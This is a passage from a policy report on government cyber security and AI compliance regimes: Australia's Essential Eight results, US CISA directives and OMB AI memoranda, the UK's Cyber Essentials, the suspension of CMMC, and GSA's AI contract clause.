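ASD doesn't name the bodies that fall short, reasonably arguing that this would help attackers choose a target. This means no department head has to explain a bad result in public. Ministers receive a security report from each department, but voters and journalists see only the averages.

### The stricter test of November 2023

ASD rewrote the maturity model partway through the survey year and raised the requirements for Level 2, so the fall from 25% to 15% did not mean that departments had switched their protections off.

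Multi-factor authentication changed the most. Earlier versions did not specify which proofs of identity counted, so some bodies paired a password with a security question, a biometric or a "trusted signal". The new version required something the user has as well as something the user knows. At Level 2 the method also had to resist phishing, which ruled out codes that users could be tricked into typing into a fake website. The share of bodies at Level 2 fell from 54% to 23%, and had recovered only to 34% by 2025.

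ASD also tightened application control, which lets a computer run only approved programs. It moved the requirement to apply Microsoft's list of risky programs to block from Level 3 down to Level 2, and asked bodies to review their rules every year. For backups, ASD asked bodies to set priorities by how critical data is to their work, instead of copying only what they considered "important".

ASD wrote in *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024) that the new requirements "may account for" the fall, and a year later it called them the primary reason. The details mostly support this, because the three strategies still below their 2023 scores in 2025 are the three whose changes ASD singles out. But the revision also tightened patching deadlines, and both patching scores rose. So a stricter rule doesn't always lower a score, and some of the drop elsewhere probably reflects real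 difficulty in meeting the new rules.

This happened because the PSPF requires "Maturity Level 2" and leaves ASD to define it, so whenever ASD revises the model, the duty tightens without a new order. That is valuable because it keeps the duty current as attackers change their methods. The burden falls on a department that spent two years and its budget reaching the old Level 2 and then found itself out of compliance.

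Departments complained for years that the requirements kept changing, and ASD eventually accepted the point. Chris Horlyck, head of cyber security resilience at ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to iTnews that bodies had appeared to go backwards without their security getting worse. ASD Essentials, which succeeded the Essential Eight in October 2026, is partly a response. ASD designed it so that it could add advice without "creating regulatory impacts", according to techpartner.news' *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series*. That would spare departments unexpected new requirements, but somebody would have to decide each time whether new advice becomes compulsory.

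### Old systems and money

Many bodies cannot meet some controls because their systems are too old. Vendors no longer issue security updates for such "legacy" systems, and an old program may not work with modern log-in methods. In 2025, 59% of bodies told ASD that legacy technology had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight. The share was 52% in 2023 and peaked at 71% in 2024, the year the overall score was lowest. The two explanations for the low score probably overlap, because when a rule gets harder, more old systems cannot meet it.

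When ASD asked for the main reason these systems were still running, 34% of bodies cited a lack of dedicated funding and 30% the lack of a workable replacement. An order alone provides neither, and the government had not necessarily funded what it told departments to achieve. Still, 91% of bodies had planned work to improve their cyber security, and 83% of those had funded it. Replacing a payments system that has run for decades can take longer than the three years since the duty began.

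Compensating controls are the official way around this problem. In 2023, 25% of bodies reached Level 2 when these controls were counted, and 17% when they were not. However, the substitutes may not give equal protection. The Australian National Audit Office examined the department that runs Parliament House, which had suffered a well-known cyber incident in 2019. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that the department was relying on risk-management measures to cover gaps in seven strategies, and that these measures fell short of the required standard in all seven. One department proves little about the rest, but the finding is a reason to treat the 25% figure as an upper limit.

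### 92% effective, 22% at the required level

In the same month that ASD published its 22% figure, the government published a much more favourable one from the PSPF's own yearly assessment. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) Assessment Report 2024–25*, 92% of entities rated their compliance as effective overall, 8% as moderate and none as low. ASD's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience* gave both figures in one statement.

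Most of the gap comes from what each exercise counts. The PSPF covers six areas of security, including technology, so a department can offset weak computer security with good locks and well-vetted staff, which ASD's score doesn't allow. The two also cover different groups, since the PSPF figure leaves out bodies that have no duty under it.

IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* notes that 79% of entities rated themselves effective even in technology, the weakest of the six areas. At most about two in five of the same group had reached Level 2, which the PSPF requires. So more than a third must have rated their technology security effective while missing one of its central requirements. ASD attributes some discrepancy to the different assessment models, which is fair, but a minister who reads only the 92% figure would not see the gap.

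Both exercises depend on self-assessment. The government has announced plans for a pilot to verify the answers, citing the "optimism bias" this creates. Outside checks are still rare. ASD's specialists carried out seven maturity assessments of high-priority bodies in 2024–25. In an earlier assessment that began in July 2023, they made 20 critical findings at one body.

Australian government bodies cannot inflate one set of security figures, because ASD collects it by scanning their systems from the internet. It does this every quarter and sends each body a list of its problems. One scan checks whether an email domain tells receiving servers to reject or quarantine messages that forge its address. The share of government domains with this protection rose from 5% in 2018 to 85% by May 2025. The last jump came from a few bodies that run many domains, and only about half of bodies had protected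 at least 90% of their own. Still, the change is far larger than any in the Essential Eight results. The protection is also far easier to put in place, since it takes a few published records for each domain rather than new software on thousands of machines.

Scans can also miss servers. The measured share of servers with adequate website encryption fell between 2024 and 2025, mostly because ASD got better at finding servers it had previously missed.

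### Binding directives in the United States

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, each US agency runs its own security programme. HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services' Compliance* explains that each agency's inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency but independent of its managers, must evaluate that programme every year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also issues "binding operational directives", which order civilian agencies to do a particular thing by a particular date.

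A December 2024 directive covered cloud services such as email and document storage. CISA had written baselines of secure settings for them, and agencies had until June 2025 to apply the mandatory ones. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security later found that 88 of 102 agencies had not complied on time and that 78 were still not compliant in February 2026, eight months after the deadline (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*).

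The number of fully compliant agencies rose from 14 to 24. The count is all-or-nothing, like ASD's, so an agency missing one setting is counted the same as one that ignored the order. But the gaps included basic failures, such as not enforcing multi-factor authentication or not blocking outdated log-in methods. These are settings on services the agencies already use, so old equipment and tight budgets are a weaker excuse here than in Australia.

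The inspector general blamed a lack of power. The directives are legally compulsory, but CISA cannot make an agency comply. In government generally, the agency that writes a control rarely controls the budget or career of the person who has to apply it. Responsibility is also divided in Australia, where ASD defines the levels, another department runs the PSPF, and each body is legally responsible for its own systems.

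CISA's orders on software flaws are narrower. In October 2026, CISA gave agencies only days to fix critical flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on, because hackers were already exploiting them, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026). Such an order specifies the flaw and the deadline, so an agency can find out fairly quickly whether it has complied.

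CISA changed the general rule behind such orders in June 2026. CISA (2026) describes the new directive as combining two earlier ones, from 2019 on systems that face the internet and from 2021 on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Agencies must now fix the riskiest flaws quickly and may put off the others. CyberScoop lists four things that make a flaw urgent:

- it affects a system exposed to the public;
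- an attacker can automate the whole attack;
- it lets the attacker take control of the system;
- there is evidence that attackers are already using it.

The American rule differs from Cyber Essentials, where a severity score of 7 starts a 14-day deadline whether or not anyone is using the flaw. It puts effort where attacks are happening, but takes more judgement to apply. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA tied the change to AI, which is increasing the number of flaws found and shortening the time before attackers use them. The directive binds only agencies, though CISA urged everyone else to copy it.

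The order has already reached some companies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires its providers to follow matching rules by 7 December 2026. An order to departments can therefore spread to suppliers within months if a programme already approves those suppliers for government use.

Checking compliance from the centre is still hard. CISA runs a monitoring programme that collects data from agencies' networks, and GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, has recommended that CISA fix problems with the quality of that data.

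### Orders about AI

In 2025 the Australian government banned products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from its systems. The ban was one of five mandatory directions that the PSPF assessment covered for 2024–25. Others banned software from the Russian company Kaspersky and required a stocktake of technology. According to IDM, every entity reported full compliance with all five.

These were also self-reports, but one can be compared with another record. A July 2024 direction made membership of ASD's cyber security partnership programme compulsory. ASD's figures show that 99% of the bodies under the duty had joined by June 2025, so the claim of full compliance was very nearly right.

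The contrast with the Essential Eight matters because the same government gave both orders to the same bodies. A department only has to join a programme or remove a product once, but it must keep every system at Level 2 while the definition of that level changes. The DeepSeek ban also required much less than an AI baseline would. It protects government data from a supplier, but it doesn't secure an AI system against attack or limit what the system does to the public.

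American orders have tried the second of these. They come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Its memorandum M-24-10, of March 2024, covered AI uses that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to those uses, including an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions, monitoring and human oversight. If they couldn't, they had to stop using the system unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

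The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21. The new version kept much of the structure but used a single category, "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies got a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place:

- testing before deployment;
- an impact assessment;
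- continued monitoring;
- training for the staff who operate the system;
- human oversight and the ability to intervene;
- a way for affected people to appeal;
- feedback from users and the public.

It dropped an earlier duty to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable.

This order is tougher than Australia's in one respect. An Australian department that misses Level 2 reports its score and carries on, while an American agency that cannot meet the AI practices is supposed to switch the system off. That threat is credible for a new chatbot, but much less so for a system that an agency already relies on to process claims.

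The weak points are the decisions left to agencies. Each agency judges which of its uses are high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a practice, provided the agency reports the waiver to OMB and publishes a summary. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag suspicious claims, and a caseworker reviews every flag. The agency could argue that the use is not high-impact because the caseworker makes the decision. If caseworkers accept nearly every flag, the argument is wrong, but nobody outside the office would know. ASD can count unprotected email domains over the internet, but it could not see how much a caseworker trusts a model's score.

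A perfect compliance figure under such an order would mean only that agencies had completed the paperwork for the uses they had listed themselves. Like ETSI's standard, the practices set no pass marks, so an agency could get a bad test result and still comply.

Some of these problems can be fixed with tools that worked for older baselines. Central government could compare each agency's published inventory of AI uses with purchase records and network traffic to find unlisted systems, much as ASD's scans find forgotten servers. It could also write more of the order as single actions with deadlines, such as registering every AI system, removing shared accounts, or cutting an assistant's access to payment systems. These would mostly be AI security requirements. For AI safety, an order can require an agency to run a test and publish the result, but any improvement to a rented model depends on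 what the government can write into its contracts.

Changing requirements would be a bigger problem for AI than they were for the Essential Eight, because AI tests go out of date much faster. A government that required its departments to meet "the current version" of an AI test would record falling compliance almost every year and learn little from it. It could avoid this by giving departments a fixed period to adopt each new version and publishing their results against both the old and new versions during that period.

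## Cyber security requirements in government contracts

Private companies hold a great deal of government information on their own computers. A minister can order a department to patch its laptops but cannot order a machine shop to do the same. The government can, however, refuse to buy from the shop if it does not. Britain and the United States have both used this power for about a decade. The British scheme has grown steadily at little cost to the government, while the US defence department suspended the central part of its scheme in July 2026, four months before that part was due to begin.

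### How a clause works

A contract clause must specify which suppliers it covers, what proof they must provide, which of their own suppliers must comply, and what happens to a firm that doesn't. The US defence department has set out these terms in the most detail. Its clause enforces the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking that suppliers meet security requirements, most of which were already in their contracts.

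Coverage depends on the information a supplier handles. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, the clause applies to any company that will process, store or transmit one of two kinds of information on its own systems. Federal contract information is material that comes out of a contract and that the government doesn't intend to publish. Controlled unclassified information, which SP 800-171 protects, is more sensitive. Firms that sell the department only ordinary commercial products are exempt. The programme has three levels, and before the suspension the department planned to check them like this:

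| Level | Information | Requirements | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Self-assessment every three years, or an outside assessment if the information is defence-related |
| 3 | Controlled information for critical programmes | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessment every three years |

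Suppose the department wants brackets for an aircraft and the drawings are controlled information. The programme manager decides that the work needs Level 2, and the contracting officer writes this into the invitation to bid. Each bidder must have a current Level 2 result in a government database and a statement from one of its senior officials that the company still complies. The contracting officer must check the database and cannot award the contract to a company with no entry. A bidder may leave some requirements unfinished at that point, but must complete them within 180 days.

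If the winner sends the drawings to a plating shop, the flow-down term obliges the winner to impose the requirement on the shop. The shop must then impose it on anyone else it passes the drawings to.

A company without a valid result loses the sale. One that makes a false statement can face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money from those who knowingly bill it dishonestly. *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running log by the compliance software company Secureframe, records one such case. LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed the Navy on two contracts without meeting their security requirements. Government assessors had scored it minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110.

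The British rule is much simpler, because a bidder needs only a Cyber Essentials certificate, which lasts a year.

### Cyber Essentials in British contracts

The UK government introduced that rule, for contracts involving certain personal or financial data, within months of launching the scheme in 2014. The number of certificates issued each year has grown slowly but steadily since then. Certification Bodies were issuing over 15,000 a year by 2019 and more than 30,000 in 2022, according to the NCSC. In the year to March 2025 they issued 49,248 (37,298 basic and 11,950 Plus), 19% more than the year before. Most certificates at both levels go to micro and small organisations, so the scheme is reaching the firms that the agency worried about pricing out.

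Uptake is still tiny, at under 1% of the UK's roughly 5.5 million private businesses. This share counts basic certificates, which are the better guide to participation because an organisation needs one before it can get Plus. Most private businesses are sole traders with no staff, and some of them have little to protect, but the share is below 3% even among the 1.4 million or so that employ anyone. If basic certificates kept growing by 19% a year, they would take nearly eight years to reach a tenth of employers.

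DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), carried out by the research firm Pye Tait, surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse. The most common main reason for first certifying, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it. If the survey is representative, government contracts would account for about 13,000 of the basic certificates in the latest year. The organisations also reported that a third of the contracts they had signed in the previous twelve months required certification, though that figure includes contracts with private customers.

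The survey doesn't show how many firms looked at the requirement and decided not to bid, or how far the rule changed anyone's security. Respondents thought it highly likely that they would have put the five controls in place without the scheme. If they are right, the government's rule mostly produced proof of what firms were already doing. The evaluators had some reason to suspect that respondents were overconfident. Several of the organisations they interviewed said that applying for the certificate had exposed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

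Applicants pay for the marking, and the evaluation describes the cost to the government as minimal. The failure rate is 1.1%, so a firm that prepares properly has little reason to fear that applying will lose it a contract.

### From a clause to a certification programme

The US defence department started with a much longer list of requirements, SP 800-171. In 2016 it changed its contract rules so that suppliers holding controlled information had to meet them. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the rules gave the department no way to check whether suppliers did.

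By 2019, the department's inspector general had found that companies were not applying the requirements consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The department announced CMMC that year. Congress then ordered it to develop a framework for improving its suppliers' security by 1 February 2020, according to a Federal Register notice.

The department published the first version in September 2020. It had five levels and would have required every company it covered to get an outside or government assessment. Small firms make up roughly three-quarters of the defence supply base, and many objected to the complexity and the cost. In November 2021 the department suspended its pilots and announced a simpler design with three levels, which let lower-risk companies assess themselves. The rule establishing that design took until October 2024, and the rule that put it into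 contracts came into force on 10 November 2025, nine years after the original clause.

The department planned to phase in the checks:

- Phase I, from November 2025, brought in self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2.
- Phase II, from November 2026, would have required outside assessment for many contracts involving controlled information.
- Phase III, from November 2027, would have added government assessments at Level 3.
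- Phase IV, from November 2028, would have extended the rules to every covered contract.

Phase II depended on private assessment firms that the department did not control. These firms need approval from a non-profit body called The Cyber AB, and they must pass a government Level 2 assessment themselves before they can assess anyone else. By December 2025 there were 92 approved firms, with 633 certified assessors. Another 14 firms had passed their own assessment but were not yet approved, and a further 14 were still waiting to be assessed.

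GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials answered that assessors were outside their control and that senior leaders could grant waivers. GAO wasn't satisfied, because frequent waivers would return the department to where it had been before CMMC. SBA Office of Advocacy's *Comment Letter CMMC Program Proposed Rule* (2024) had already raised the number of assessment firms and the cost to small businesses as concerns. In Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (May 2026), experts said the programme needed thousands of assessors.

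### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase II and everything scheduled after it. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote in a memo that compliance cost too much, there were too few assessors, and the rules were "actively forcing innovative new entrants and small businesses to opt out" of defence work (quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, 2026). The Department of War's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), presented the suspension as part of a wider drive to buy faster and from more suppliers.

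The assessor shortage is the best documented of the three reasons. The evidence that firms were leaving is weaker. The Small Business Administration's statement welcoming the decision (SBA, 2026) describes pressures that caused many firms "to leave or consider leaving" defence work, but gives no count of either group.

Most of the legal duties remained in force:

- Companies that hold controlled information must still meet all 110 requirements of SP 800-171.
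- They must still assess themselves, and a senior official must confirm each year that they comply.
- They must still report cyber incidents.
- The government can still send its own assessors to selected companies.

Outside assessment was the main requirement dropped. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), contracting officers had to remove it from open invitations to bid and could ask only for self-assessment from then on.

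McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that, during the review, the department would also point suppliers to a much shorter practical benchmark, a campaign called "Brilliant at the Basics" with top-ten lists for office IT and industrial equipment. A supplier that does everything on those lists could still be in breach of its contract, since the 110 requirements are unchanged.

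### Two estimates of the cost

The department and the Small Business Administration published very different figures, mostly because they counted different things.

| Estimate for a small firm | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defence department, outside assessment | $104,670 over three years | Staff time, the assessor's fee and yearly statements |
| Small Business Administration, outside assessment | Up to $593,800 | Total cost of compliance |
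| Small Business Administration, self-assessment | Up to $388,600 | Total cost of compliance |

The department's figure leaves out the cost of putting the controls in place, as Washington Technology's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026) explains. The department reasoned that contractors should have done this years ago, when SP 800-171 first entered their contracts. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, puts the assessor's share at about $31,000. The rest is mostly the company's time preparing documents and taking part in the assessment.

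The Small Business Administration's figures cover all costs, including new systems, and they are what costs "can reach", so they describe the top of the range. The agency published only totals, with no breakdown or method. Davies later cited its data to say that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized firms more than $7 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*. Divided among the 120,000 small firms that the agency counts, that is about $58,000 a firm each year. That is a lot for a workshop with 15 staff, but the typical bill is probably well below the headline figures.

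Even on the agency's figures, the outside assessment accounts for less than half of the cost. A firm that assesses itself may spend up to $388,600, about two-thirds of the higher total, and the suspension doesn't help that firm. The $205,200 gap between the two figures is only a rough measure of what outside assessment adds, because firms that qualify for self-assessment may hold less sensitive information and have simpler systems.

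The assessor's fee comes to about 5% of the higher total. For many firms, the main change was that someone would check whether they met the requirements. A company that had signed contracts since 2016 without meeting SP 800-171 had saved the cost of the controls, and an outside assessment would have forced it to pay. It is hard to sympathise with that company, but a new entrant faces the same cost without having had the savings. CSIS notes that a firm seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it can compete. On a fixed-price contract, it can recover that money only by including it in future bids, whereas an established supplier with a compliant network has already absorbed the cost.

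Some of the expense is avoidable. Large contractors have been demanding Level 2 from subcontractors that don't handle controlled information, in case those firms handle it later. The caution is sensible for the large contractor, but it puts 110 requirements on a firm that needed 15. Unclear labelling also adds expense. If a department office marks documents as controlled when they aren't, or doesn't say which ones are, suppliers have to assume they are controlled.

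### How assessors and industry replied

The department set up a task force to review the programme within 60 days and asked industry seven questions, which SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) reproduced. It received more than 1,100 responses. Davies told a cyber security conference in September that over half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). This is weak evidence of what industry as a whole thinks, because people who find a rule expensive are more likely to write in than people who have complied with it.

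Callye Keen, who runs a small manufacturer in Virginia, told reporters the choice was between meeting CMMC and buying a robot or hiring another engineer (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026)). Universities asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (2026)).

Other trade bodies wanted the department to fix the programme and keep the requirements. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, asked it "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements", according to Secureframe. The National Defense Industrial Association and several other groups blamed much of the cost on unclear marking of controlled information. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now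 let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

The strongest defence came from The Cyber AB (2026), which approves the assessment firms and so has an interest in their survival. It argued that self-assessment had failed and that the government could never hire enough inspectors, which left only private assessors. About 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates since early 2025. Around 80% of the assessment firms are small businesses, and they had all met the same 110 requirements without a defence contract to charge the cost to. That shows a small firm can meet the requirements, but these firms sell cyber security expertise, which a metal shop doesn't have on its payroll.

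The Cyber AB said it had paid for an outside IT provider, a government version of Microsoft's cloud, and a practice assessment. It also had to write and maintain a large set of documents, which it thought out of proportion to their effect on security. It said the controls that reduced risk most were multi-factor authentication, limits on access, logging and patching. Cyber Essentials covers all of these except logging.

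### What has happened since

Davies had told reporters that the task force would need about 15 days after its 60-day review to write up its recommendations, and that she hoped to publish them soon afterwards, which suggested publication in early October. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems. Phase II was still suspended on 23 November.

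In September, Davies had described the direction she wanted. She thought a check on a single date showed too little about a company's security, and she complained that CMMC ignored factory machinery. SP 800-171 was written only to protect information such as drawings, not to stop a ransomware attack on a production line. Adding requirements for production lines would address a real gap, but it would also give small manufacturers more to pay for.

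A Senate defence bill would create grants of up to $100,000 to help firms pay for Level 2 assessments, but it stalled in a procedural vote in July. The $50 million budget for the grants would cover 500 firms at the maximum amount.

The requirements may also spread to other departments' suppliers. In June 2026 the body that writes general federal purchasing rules again proposed that nearly all federal contractors holding controlled information should meet SP 800-171, this time its third revision. Companies would declare their own compliance rather than being checked by outside assessors. A firm with both defence and civilian customers could have to meet two versions of the standard at once.

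### Why one scheme grew and the other stalled

Assessors do much more work for an American Level 2 certificate than for a basic British one. In Britain, 927 assessors handled 49,248 certificates in a year, or about 53 each. The United States had more than 1,100 certified assessors by August 2026 and had produced about 2,000 certificates since early 2025. For a basic British certificate, the assessor marks a questionnaire about five controls. A Level 2 assessor examines policies and technical records, interviews staff and tests selected measures, checking 320 separate points across 110 requirements.

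The number of American certificates rose from 1,074 in March to about 2,000 in August, or roughly 200 a month. If 20,000 companies had needed one, certifying them all at that rate would have taken more than eight years. The Cyber AB expected there to be enough capacity by the end of 2028, and it may have been right, since Phase II would have applied to new contracts as they came up, not to every supplier on the first day. But until then, the department would have had to tolerate long queues or grant many waivers.

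British assessment capacity also had time to grow. The scheme had 129 Certification Bodies in 2016 and 380 by 2025. They had paying customers throughout, because some firms needed a certificate for government work and others wanted one for their own reasons. The American programme set a fixed date by which thousands of companies would need a service that hardly anyone provided. Few people will train as assessors before they are sure of customers, and most contractors will wait to book an assessment until they are sure they need it.

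The threat of refusing to buy is also stronger when the buyer has other suppliers. A British department that wants a payroll service can usually choose among several certified bidders. If the only firm that makes a particular valve for a submarine fails its assessment, the US defence department must either waive the rule or go without the valve. In its memo, the department complained that critical suppliers were being frozen out of the market, which is what an enforced procurement requirement does to suppliers that don't comply.

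The department should not necessarily have copied Cyber Essentials. The five British controls are meant to stop attackers who use publicly known tools, and foreign intelligence services that want weapons designs have better ones. CMMC Level 1, which most resembles the basic British scheme, has 15 requirements and a yearly self-assessment, and it has continued through the suspension. The difficulty came from combining a long list of requirements with outside assessment of companies that had never fully met them.

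The department now also has a credibility problem. It suspended CMMC in 2021 and again in 2026, and both times the companies that had delayed spending were better off than those that had prepared. The Cyber AB asked it to ensure that the 2,000 existing certificates keep their value under any replacement rules. Some large contractors still want to see the certificates, but the two suspensions give suppliers a reason to wait before paying for an assessment ahead of the next deadline.

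## AI requirements in government contracts

The US government has begun writing contract terms for AI while its main cyber security programme for suppliers is on hold. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from. It drafted an AI clause in March 2026, rewrote it twice, and made it compulsory for new contracts on 19 October. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* called the first version the most comprehensive attempt yet to define what contractors owe the government when they supply AI.

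Few of the clause's duties concern safety. While GSA was drafting the clause, the defence department was pressing one of its AI suppliers to remove limits on military use of the supplier's model.

### Two drafts

GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. These include the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated deals, so a supplier that accepts the clause once could be bound by it in orders from many agencies.

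GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March as part of an update to the Schedule. After strong criticism, it postponed the draft and published a rewrite for comment on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The table is based on the March text and the comparison in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

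| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, unless they are built into a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of models from US companies, but may use incidental foreign components |
| Government's right to use the system | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes of the contract, with the features the supplier sells commercially |
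| Companies behind the main contractor | One category, "Service Provider" | Four roles, each with its own flow-down terms |
| Political neutrality | Required, with "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as the example of a dogma | Required, without the example |
| Trade secrets | Government keeps documents confidential | Contractor need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |

The narrower scope left out many AI systems. Those that score loan applications or flag suspicious benefit claims, for example, usually aren't language models, so the clause didn't cover them, even though their mistakes can leave someone without an income.

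The March ban on foreign components would have been nearly impossible to obey, since AI software everywhere uses open-source code and published research from many countries. The June draft allowed both, as long as they didn't introduce security risks or foreign control.

The June draft's biggest change for safety was to replace the government's broad right to use the system with one tied to each contract. Under the March draft, a system could not refuse a request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not oblige anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals learned in training could have stayed. But developers would probably have had to remove separate filters around the model for government users, such as one that blocks questions about making weapons, unless a law required them.

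### Who has to accept the terms

The March draft made the main contractor responsible for every company whose AI it used. The June draft tried to give each company its own duties, and sorted them into four roles based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework:

- the developer, which trains the model or makes it available;
- the system operator, which hosts and runs the model (ETSI uses the same term for a deployer);
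- the system integrator, which configures the model for a particular use;
- the service provider, which delivers the finished product to government users.

Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the terms would reach companies that had no part in the main contract. Suppose a consultancy builds a tool that answers veterans' questions about their benefits. It downloads a free model, rents servers from a cloud company and writes the system prompt itself. The consultancy is the integrator and the service provider, the cloud company is the operator, and both can sign contracts that include the required terms. The developer is the company that published the model, which has no contract with anyone involved and may not know the tool exists.

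GSA had received more than 75 comments when the comment period closed in August, and many concerned this problem. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia expected the rule to shut open models out of government work because their publishers could not meet its terms. Palantir, whose software runs other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A contractors' coalition said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a provider's staff from reviewing what users typed.

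The Professional Services Council, the trade body that had asked the defence department to improve CMMC rather than weaken it, was more positive. It welcomed the narrower rights for the government but wanted a phased timetable and a fix for open models (PSC, 2026).

On 28 September GSA announced a final version and gave way on most of these points. It used a "class deviation", a departure from its own purchasing rules that it can adopt without formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describe the main changes:

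- The clause applies only when the government is buying AI, not when a contractor uses AI internally.
- It now expressly covers document and productivity tools with a language model inside.
- The four roles are gone, and the terms flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data.
- Limits on foreign control don't flow down to fully open models, whose publishers release the code and training data as well as the weights. Models with only their weights published get no such exemption.
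- If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier pays at most 25% of the value of the affected order towards the cost of removing the system.

The main contractor remains responsible for the whole clause. It must use its best efforts to vet its subcontractors and must report a material violation within 72 hours. GSA also planned to add the clause to the Schedule on 6 November. It has given no date for formal rulemaking, which will include another round of comments.

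The process took less than eight months from first draft to binding term. The defence department took nine years to get from its original clause to the rule that put CMMC into contracts. But GSA can also withdraw a deviation without formal rulemaking, so suppliers may be wary of spending heavily to comply.

Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's head of external affairs, had told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That rule suits duties about data, such as the defence department's flow-down terms, but not AI safety requirements. Whether a model will explain how to attack a power station depends mostly on how its developer trained it, and the developer may never see any government data. The change that made GSA's clause workable therefore also made it poorly suited to safety terms, at least where the contractor builds on a downloaded model.

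### The "unbiased AI principles"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, to stop agencies from buying AI models with built-in "ideological biases or social agendas". In December the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance directing agencies to revise their purchasing policies and requiring AI contractors to disclose and document more about their systems. GSA's clause was partly a response to that guidance.

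The March draft set two principles for AI systems. A system had to be truthful when users asked for facts or analysis, which included admitting uncertainty where the evidence was incomplete or contradictory. It also had to be neutral and nonpartisan, and the contractor could not deliberately build "partisan or ideological judgments" into the system's answers.

An agency can roughly test truthfulness with questions that have known answers, but neutrality is much harder to test. If an official asks for a summary of the research on minimum wages and employment, economists will disagree about which studies deserve the most weight, and any weighting could look partisan to somebody. Two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same answer, as they could on whether a jailbreak took enough effort.

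GSA also reserved the right to run its own tests and keep them secret. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass the tests, but a supplier that fails doesn't learn what to fix. The June draft improved on this by requiring written notice, a chance to correct the problem and enough information to understand the government's finding.

The final version mostly drops the phrase. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

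Under the new wording, the government can still ask how a supplier tests for compliance with the principles, and can assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought could mean very different things to different people. It can also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another rights group, thought an official could still use the new wording to coerce a supplier, but that it left much less room for this than the drafts had.

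### Four safety duties out of 31

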